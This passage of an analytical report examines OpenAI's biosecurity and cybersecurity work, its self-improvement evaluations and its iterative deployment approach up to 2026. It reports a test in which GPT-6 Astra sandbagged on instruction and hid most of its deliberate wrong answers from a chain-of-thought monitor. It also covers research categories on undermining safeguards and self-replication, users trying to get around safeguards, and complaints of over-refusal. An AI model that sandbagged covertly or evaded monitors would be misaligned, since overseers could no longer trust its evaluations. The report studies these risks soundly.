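On 31 January 2024, six weeks after publishing the framework, OpenAI reported the experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The experiment tested whether GPT-4 gave people better information about making a biological threat than they could already find online. OpenAI meant the test to be a "tripwire" that would warn it when a model needed closer study.

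The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

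People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average:

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (the answer includes the key steps) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (it includes the necessary details) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 made no clear difference to how original the answers were, how long the tasks took or how difficult people found them.

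None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups give 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two or three of these would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons each result would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

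DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered the study under the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and called the added risk negligible, but the results don't support that. With about 25 people in each arm, the experiment could detect only very large effects. OpenAI had chosen a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern, and experts with GPT-4 reached it somewhat more often than experts without it. The study's statistical correction reduces false alarms, but OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real danger can be much worse.

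The footnote doesn't prove the opposite either, because researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can often find one that looks significant, and OpenAI didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous. An earlier study by Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models did not yet improve access to this kind of information. OpenAI thought its results might differ because its study had more participants and gave some of them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

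Only the experts received the unrestricted version of GPT-4, which is probably the experiment's most serious weakness. The students were the closest match to the people with basic training in the framework's definition of High, although they were more experienced than OpenAI had expected. But they used the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI had sensible security reasons for limiting access to the unrestricted version, but the framework called for testing models without safeguards, and this experiment didn't measure how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would help a novice.

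OpenAI also learned that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had realised. Since bioterrorism is still rare, the company concluded that a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise was more likely to be the obstacle. A written test can't measure how much a model helps with either.

### Los Alamos and practical laboratory work

In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that would test practical skills. Experts and novices would carry out a harmless procedure made up of routine tasks, such as growing cells. They could show their equipment to GPT-4o through a camera and ask it for help. The researchers would measure how much the model improved the participants' work, using the harmless tasks as stand-ins for more dangerous ones.

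Erick LeBrun, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said that measuring the potential biological dangers of AI remained "largely unexplored" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). The project arose partly from OpenAI's threat list and partly from a White House executive order that had directed the national laboratories to help evaluate advanced models.

The announcement included no budget or completion date. According to an OpenAI timeline, Los Alamos published a report that October on o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In June 2025 OpenAI still listed laboratory studies of novices among the further research it was investing in.

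In a later announcement about working with the US Department of Energy, OpenAI described the Los Alamos evaluations alongside its efforts to speed up science. The two are related because a test of how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory also indicates how useful it would be to scientists who pay to use it.

### Safeguards for High capability

OpenAI began preparing safeguards without waiting for the laboratory studies. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), it wrote that it expected its next models to reach High. It acknowledged that its tests relied on assumptions that were hard to check, but considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

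OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly harmful requests. On subjects with both good and bad uses, such as virology, it trained them to give the general public explanations but not step-by-step instructions. Automated monitors blocked suspicious answers and sent them for further review, by people when necessary. OpenAI could then suspend the user's account or, in the worst cases, contact the police. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company wanted "near perfection" and needed human reviewers to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

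OpenAI also hired outside red teams to attack the whole system. This was harder in biology than in most fields because few people are skilled at both breaking safeguards and judging whether an answer about biology is dangerous. For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI therefore paired biologists with people experienced in breaking safeguards.

OpenAI had already put early versions of these protections on models such as o3, which was below the High threshold, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review process. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

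The threat list clearly affected the work here, because OpenAI needed these safeguards before it could release the model. Nearly all of them protected against misuse rather than misalignment.

### Investments and sponsored access in biology

In the June 2025 statement, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security would become sectors that "will pencil out for investors", and promised to help make this happen. That October, it joined Founders Fund and Lux Capital in investing $30 million in Valthos, a New York company whose software is meant to detect and counter engineered biological threats (OECD, *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats*, 2025).

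In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio. TechInformed lists the other investors as Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. Red Queen Bio planned to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and develop medical countermeasures in advance. Co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi wanted defences to grow at least as fast as the abilities of people trying to exploit AI, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

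Both sums are totals from several investors, so OpenAI's own share was smaller. These were investments, not grants, and OpenAI could profit if the companies do well, which can create conflicts of interest. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, notes that the company partners with leading AI developers. Red Queen Bio may therefore have to study threats from models made by one of its own shareholders.

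In May 2026 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives approved organisations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model introduced the month before. One early recipient was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Screening fits what OpenAI learned in 2024, because it can stop an attacker who needs physical material, whichever AI model they used for information. OpenAI also named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics, but did not state the value of their access.

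A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan, with no budget, for medical countermeasures, early warning systems, diagnostics and outbreak response. It also covered measures that don't depend on drugs or vaccines, such as cleaner air and better respirators. OpenAI said people should judge the plan by results such as faster countermeasures and earlier warnings. It also promised to study both how models could increase misuse and how they could help defenders.

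### Cybersecurity before trusted access

OpenAI started its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, six months before its Preparedness Framework made cybersecurity a category, so its interest in the subject didn't begin with the framework. Spending later increased, probably in large part because the models were becoming more capable.

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag hacking exercises in 2025, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason was that models could work for longer periods. He also thought defenders would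 easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible.

OpenAI used safeguards similar to those for biology, training models to refuse, monitoring users and hiring experts to attack the system. But withholding information works less well in cybersecurity. Most people never need detailed laboratory instructions for virology, whereas to show that a flaw is real, a defender often has to do much of what an attacker would. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't prevent all misuse without severely limiting defensive work.

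OpenAI therefore put more emphasis on helping defenders. Aardvark, an AI agent then in private testing, scanned a project's code for flaws and proposed fixes for its developers to approve. It had already found previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI was developing Aardvark as a product, but planned to offer it free to some noncommercial open-source projects.

OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, but named no members in December. The council would only advise, and its subject would be where useful capability ended and potential misuse began, first in cybersecurity and later in other areas of risk. OpenAI promised that this advice would inform its evaluations and safeguards. It also mentioned further cybersecurity grants, without giving amounts.

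### Trusted access and credits for defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to address the problem that defenders and attackers need the same skills. Users who prove their identity and show why they need the model can get a version that refuses fewer requests. Those who want more powerful or permissive models must accept stricter vetting and monitoring, and OpenAI can reduce or remove their access if it detects abuse.

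In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model adapted for defenders. This was a week after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. By then OpenAI was opening trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

That month OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It expected other developers, including open-source ones, to match the best existing hacking abilities soon, and argued that restricting those abilities to a few approved partners would waste the time defenders had left. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted this position with Anthropic's preference for tighter control.

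On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). In June OpenAI began letting security vendors build its models into the products they sell, according to Axios (*OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026).

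OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, days after delaying Astra over its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI also divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks, such as simulating attacks.

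The largest sum was a $1 billion commitment, which Greg Brockman announced on 3 September at a meeting of 300 security leaders (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). The commitment gives priority to organisations that provide essential services but have little money for security, such as water systems, electricity operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) mentions training, technical support and a pilot scheme with MS-ISAC, an organisation that helps American public bodies share information about cyber threats. After recent attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help.

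The $1 billion is mainly a subsidy for using Daybreak, and OpenAI wanted defenders to use it up within six months. OpenAI didn't say whether it valued this access at the price customers would normally pay or at what it costs to provide. If it used the normal price, the subsidy could cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion. OpenAI also didn't break the total down into credits, training and support. The total is a target, so it isn't yet known how much defenders will use.

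OpenAI's smaller programme for open-source security has produced clearer results. The company has committed $17 million in credits and direct support, including work with the security firms Trail of Bits and Calif. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that AI models and expert reviewers have examined 65 projects, identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches. The projects' maintainers have accepted 458 of those patches, or 69%. The number of issues overstates what the work has achieved, since some await validation or a fix. The accepted patches are better evidence because maintainers judged them worth using.

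### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The exploits could give an attacker with ordinary access to a machine complete control of it.

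GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 Linux flaws in a similar study that July. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in cybersecurity and its predecessor High, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The same results therefore helped both to assess the model's risk and to market it.

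OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also presented alignment as a reason to use the model, which OpenAI had trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This matters to customers because a company that authorises a test attack on one server doesn't want the model to break into another. It is also relevant to the framework's requirement for protection against misalignment. Respecting a stated boundary is only a small part of alignment, but OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to work on it.

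Sales had become an important part of the programme by then. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and in August the company had hired Dali Rajic from the cybersecurity software business as chief revenue officer. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would almost double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Before the release, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* that OpenAI was also planning a product to help customers deploy the model and automate repairs. The product could also serve as a safeguard, because it would let OpenAI monitor how customers used the model.

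### Is outside defence a good use of a threat list?

The published sums are almost all for outside defence and investments:

| Kind of spending | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The 2024 experiment and the Los Alamos evaluations; no sum given | Capture-the-flag and exploit tests; no sum given |
| Safeguards on OpenAI's models | Refusal training, monitoring and red teaming; no sum given | The same, plus vetting of users; no sum given |
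| Outside defence | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind; no sum given | $1 million in grants; $17 million for open-source security; up to $1 million for water systems; $1 billion mainly in subsidised access |
| Products and investments | Shares in Valthos ($30 million from all investors) and Red Queen Bio ($15 million from all investors) | Four specialised models in 2026 and paid access to them; no sum given |

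Companies have more reason to announce a gift to defenders than the cost of their own tests, so the gaps in the table don't mean that OpenAI spent little on measurement or safeguards.

The OpenAI Foundation has separately pledged $25 billion, partly for AI resilience, which broadly means society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The company announced its $1 billion for defenders in its own name, so that sum shouldn't count towards the Foundation's pledge. However, the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company and would gain if those defenders became paying customers.

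OpenAI has a good argument for spending on outside defence. A safeguard on one of its models doesn't stop an attacker who uses someone else's, and OpenAI warned in its April 2026 plan that criminals could already do real harm with mid-range systems. Repairing a flaw protects people from every attacker who would have used it. The approach especially suits cybersecurity, where developers can write a fix once and distribute it widely. Biological defences usually take longer, because people have to manufacture vaccines, install equipment or persuade DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

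The objection is that most of this help is access to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI sets the price and the discount, and chooses who qualifies. A water utility that organises its security work around Daybreak may have to pay, switch tools or stop when the subsidy runs out. OpenAI also warns of growing attacks by AI while selling some of the models most capable of carrying them out. Google and Anthropic offer vetted defenders similar access, so the threat would remain if OpenAI withdrew. But competition among the three also gives each a reason to sign up defenders early.

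Both the argument and the objection are largely right. A patch is just as useful if the company that paid for it wanted customers. But commercial interest probably leads OpenAI to favour defences that use its models over others, such as better locks on old equipment or more security staff. The investments in biodefence and the direct support for open-source maintainers are partial exceptions.

Outside defence is therefore a reasonable response to a list of threats, but the amount spent is a poor guide to how much safety research OpenAI supports. Most of the $1 billion will let people use existing models. The Superalignment Fast Grants were worth only $10 million, but they funded research on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

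## Autonomy and AI self-improvement: a tracked danger that is also a research goal

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a model's ability to do AI research as a danger, but unlike the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, it is one OpenAI wants its models to have. Since October 2025, the company has had target dates for achieving it.

### How OpenAI divided "model autonomy"

In the 2023 framework, a single category called model autonomy covered most of what a model might do without close direction. A Medium model could carry out a series of actions, for instance to rent a server or finish a small freelance job. A High model could take on open-ended machine learning tasks in a working codebase and so speed up AI research. A model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself on the internet while covering its own costs, smuggle out its own weights, or do AI research entirely by itself.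 OpenAI thought the last of these could start an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which each improvement makes the model better at improving itself. Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high.

These abilities can develop separately. A model might be an excellent research assistant and still be unable to keep itself running for a day without human help. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it made self-improvement a Tracked Category because AI research could accelerate in a way that was hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse. Self-improvement also needed different tests from the rest of the old category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because OpenAI thought the threat models for them were too immature to set thresholds.

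OpenAI added two more Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. In 2023 it had placed its tests of deception under persuasion. For each of these four categories it sketched a "potential response":

| Research Category | What the model might do | OpenAI's potential response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
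| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the true score |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with the models monitoring it, or plant flaws in safety code | Show that the safeguards hold up anyway |

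In 2023, before the split, the Preparedness team was responsible for research, testing and forecasts across the whole category, and could call on other teams, including Superalignment, for safeguards. From 2025, OpenAI had to measure a model's ability to do AI research before each major release, but could set its own pace for studying whether the model would deceive its overseers. OpenAI promised that its own staff and outside experts would work on deception and the other Research Categories, but did not name a team.

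### MLE-bench, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer

OpenAI published three large tests of this kind of ability between October 2024 and April 2025. The first scores on these tests are now mainly of historical interest.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given dataset. An AI agent received the data and instructions and had to train a model, and the researchers compared its result with the human leaderboard. The best agent, built on o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each, the figure roughly doubled.

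*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested work closer to research. Agents had to reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch by understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 small items, and an AI judge marked each one. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

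*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored models by how much they would have earned on more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. In some jobs, the model had to write code that passed tests experienced engineers had checked. In others, it had to choose between competing proposals, as the client's manager had done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have earned about $400,000.

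By September 2026 OpenAI no longer used PaperBench or SWE-Lancer in its main tests for self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests, including a new version of MLE-bench with 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative competitions from the old version and replaced others with ones from 2025 and 2026. It now ranks each answer against a set of strong AI solutions, so the new scores can't be compared with the 16.9%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the new version was already closer to saturation, the point at which models score so highly that a test can't tell them apart.

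The other four tests are closer to OpenAI's daily work:

- **Debugging:** find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. There are also six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.
- **Kernels:** write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
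- **Pretraining:** make a small language model train faster. If the original takes time t₀ and the new version takes t₁, the score is (t₀ − t₁)/t₀. The best human solution scores 72%, so it needs only about 28% of the original time.
- **Post-training:** improve an existing model in five hours on a single chip. A judge gives zero to any attempt that it classifies as cheating.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on debugging, below the level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High capability. OpenAI rated the model below High for self-improvement overall, and noted that a model's success in training a small model doesn't show that it can design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's leading models.

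That rating assumes that Astra performed as well as it could. To test whether the model could hide deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, OpenAI told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor of its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. The experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag when instructed, so it isn't evidence that the model held back on the research tests. But it makes a score just below a threshold less reassuring, and it means that sandbagging, which OpenAI's framework doesn't track, affects how far anyone can trust the result in the tracked category.

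The rating changed ten weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with openly admitting that Astra had reached High. He thought OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks were worth something, but didn't expect them to be enough when it mattered most. Astra was also Critical in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would have needed protection against misalignment even without the High self-improvement rating.

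### Why one score measures both danger and progress

A model that can find a fault in a training run saves a researcher hours of work. It can do the same for a customer's engineers, and OpenAI can charge for that. If it gets good enough, it might also improve AI faster than people can check the results. All three outcomes depend on the same skill, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

SWE-Lancer is the clearest case. It was designed to study AI's economic effects, so it measured performance in earnings, but OpenAI also used it in system cards as a test of model autonomy. The kernel test also has a direct commercial use, because faster code on OpenAI's hardware makes its models cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the model the company had just rated High as suitable for customers' "hardest projects".

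Biology and cybersecurity tests also measure useful skills, but OpenAI can try to limit those skills to trusted people. Restricting access works less well for self-improvement, because the people most able to use that skill dangerously are OpenAI's own researchers, in their normal work. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to raise scores on self-improvement tests, even though higher scores are also a safety concern.

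Building such tests still counts as safety research if someone acts on the results. In 2025 OpenAI described High as an early milestone, by which it would need to have made "significant progress" on the large investments in safety research, operations and security needed before a model became Critical. This is a sensible use for the threshold, but security, the only safeguard required at that point, protects the model from theft and does little to show that people could control much faster research. To judge whether the threshold worked, outsiders would need to know how much OpenAI had spent on safety research and operations by November 2026.

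### A research intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

Altman announced OpenAI's targets during a livestream in October 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reported that he expected an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years, uniting its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, imagined a whole research laboratory in a data centre.

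In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target, an AI research intern. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target date for the automated researcher is now March 2028.

Three days earlier OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below High, even though Pachocki, according to the newsletter Latent Space, called that model the research intern he had wanted. The two statements are compatible because the standard for High is a very good mid-career engineer, not an intern. But GPT-6 Astra was evidently close to that standard, since the next Astra model met it.

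The 2028 target is close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's first sign that a model has reached this threshold is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of twenty), with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI says the automated researcher will work under human supervision, so it might fall short of the first sign. Supervision wouldn't prevent the second, which depends only on speed. If OpenAI's research goes to plan, by about March 2028 it will probably need the safeguards that the 2025 framework left unspecified.

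### What OpenAI reported about its own research

The September report gives unusually detailed figures on OpenAI researchers' use of agents. By mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for less time in total than the human staff worked. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

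In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the first figure as more than three days of research output for each human day. That overstates the result, because OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. Eight hours spent on a failed idea add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a successful one.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had grown considerably over the same period, so agents weren't the only possible cause. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such numbers, since the tasks hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks.

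Evidence about the kind of work agents did is more informative. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August researchers were using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

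OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't separate brief corrections from rescues. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Its definition of an intern includes tasks several times as long as the four-to-eight-hour ones.

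Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also noted that most of the evidence concerned spending and volume. Both criticisms are fair, although OpenAI called its methods preliminary and published several results that weaken its own case. OpenAI's report supports the claim that agents now do a large amount of supervised research work, but it is much weaker evidence about how much faster the company's research is advancing.

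The report also suggests that this research might be hard to slow down. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work the report analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. A rule that halts development of one Critical model could similarly move much of the work to models below the threshold.

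### Is alignment still the first use?

The automated AI researcher of 2026 resembles the automated alignment researcher of 2022 and 2023. In both plans, AI does a growing share of the research while people choose the direction and judge the results. Both rest on the hope that AI can help solve alignment problems that people can't solve quickly enough alone. But OpenAI wrote in September that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help).

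The subject of the research was alignment in 2022 and 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI described a system to advance "deep learning and alignment". It said it was pursuing automated research "in part" because this could help solve alignment, and that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher. It also listed cheaper advanced AI among the benefits.

In 2022 Leike answered worries about speeding up AI by predicting that other people would automate machine learning anyway. By 2026 OpenAI was doing so itself, with a public deadline. Kahn noted a similar difficulty in an essay Pachocki published on the same day as the report. In it, Pachocki called for slower development but also gave the need for defences as a reason to keep training smarter models.

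OpenAI can fairly answer that alignment and capabilities research overlap. Most of the daily work in alignment research is ordinary machine learning, as Leike had pointed out, and agents can now help with it. An agent that fixes a broken experiment is equally useful whether the experiment is about deception or speed. But alignment research will gain ground on capabilities research only if its researchers get enough agent time and compute. OpenAI broke down its agents' work by stage, such as design, coding and analysis, which doesn't show how much was for alignment. On the published evidence, alignment is one use of automated research at OpenAI but no longer the first priority.

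## Iterative deployment: the theory that safety is learned by releasing, 2019 to 2026

The Preparedness Framework's tests mostly take place before a release. OpenAI has also long argued that many lessons about safety come after release, from watching how people use a model. It calls this approach iterative deployment and expects each release to help make the next one safer. In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Mądry credited iterative deployment with much of OpenAI's understanding of AI safety, although his team's job was to measure dangers in advance.

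### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but published only a much smaller version. The full model could write a page or more of coherent text, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

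Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that the hard part of developing a new technology is usually showing that it is possible. OpenAI had already done this by announcing its results, so withholding the model could only delay imitators.

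Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out:

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | The misuse it feared, with no cases yet |
| May | 355 million | Much lower risk than with the full model; research partners would get the larger versions |
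| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so the delay was already losing its value. In November OpenAI also had evidence that releasing the full model would add little risk, because readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the previous version's 6.72. But researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's software for detecting the full model's text caught only about 95% of it. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

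Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark concluded that someone can correctly predict what will happen but be wrong about when. By 2024 anyone could train a similar model for around $20.

### Learning from GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently in 2020, keeping the model on its own computers and letting customers use it over the internet. This brought in money and let the company watch for misuse and cut off users' access.

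OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) contains the best early evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI had been most worried about disinformation campaigns. People in earlier campaigns had written long texts by hand, so it limited the length of GPT-3's answers. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. It also stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 in ways that had featured less in its plans, such as advertising dubious medical products. OpenAI had designed the length limits by working backward from a threat and learned from real use that they did little, but the mistake did little harm because OpenAI could correct it.

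By April 2023 the company had turned this experience into a general principle. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and promised to release models gradually to more people. It also said that society needed time to adjust to more capable AI. The principle allowed for delay, since OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it.

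Clark had written that March, in a passage Willison quotes, that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of GPT-4's abilities. This supports OpenAI's point about laboratories, but it also means OpenAI had released a model without anyone fully knowing how it could be misused.

In March 2024 OpenAI told a US government agency that it was combining iterative deployment with the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2024). As an example of learning after release, it said it had worked with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It couldn't have done so if it had published the models' weights, because the hackers would have run the models on their own machines. Since 2020, then, iterative deployment had depended on OpenAI being able to monitor its users and withdraw their access.

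### The argument of March 2025

*How we think about safety and alignment* contains the fullest version of the theory. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress is continuous. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. The present system therefore resembles the next one closely enough for lessons about it to carry over.
3. Real use reveals dangers and forms of misuse that laboratory work misses.
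4. So the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the present one.

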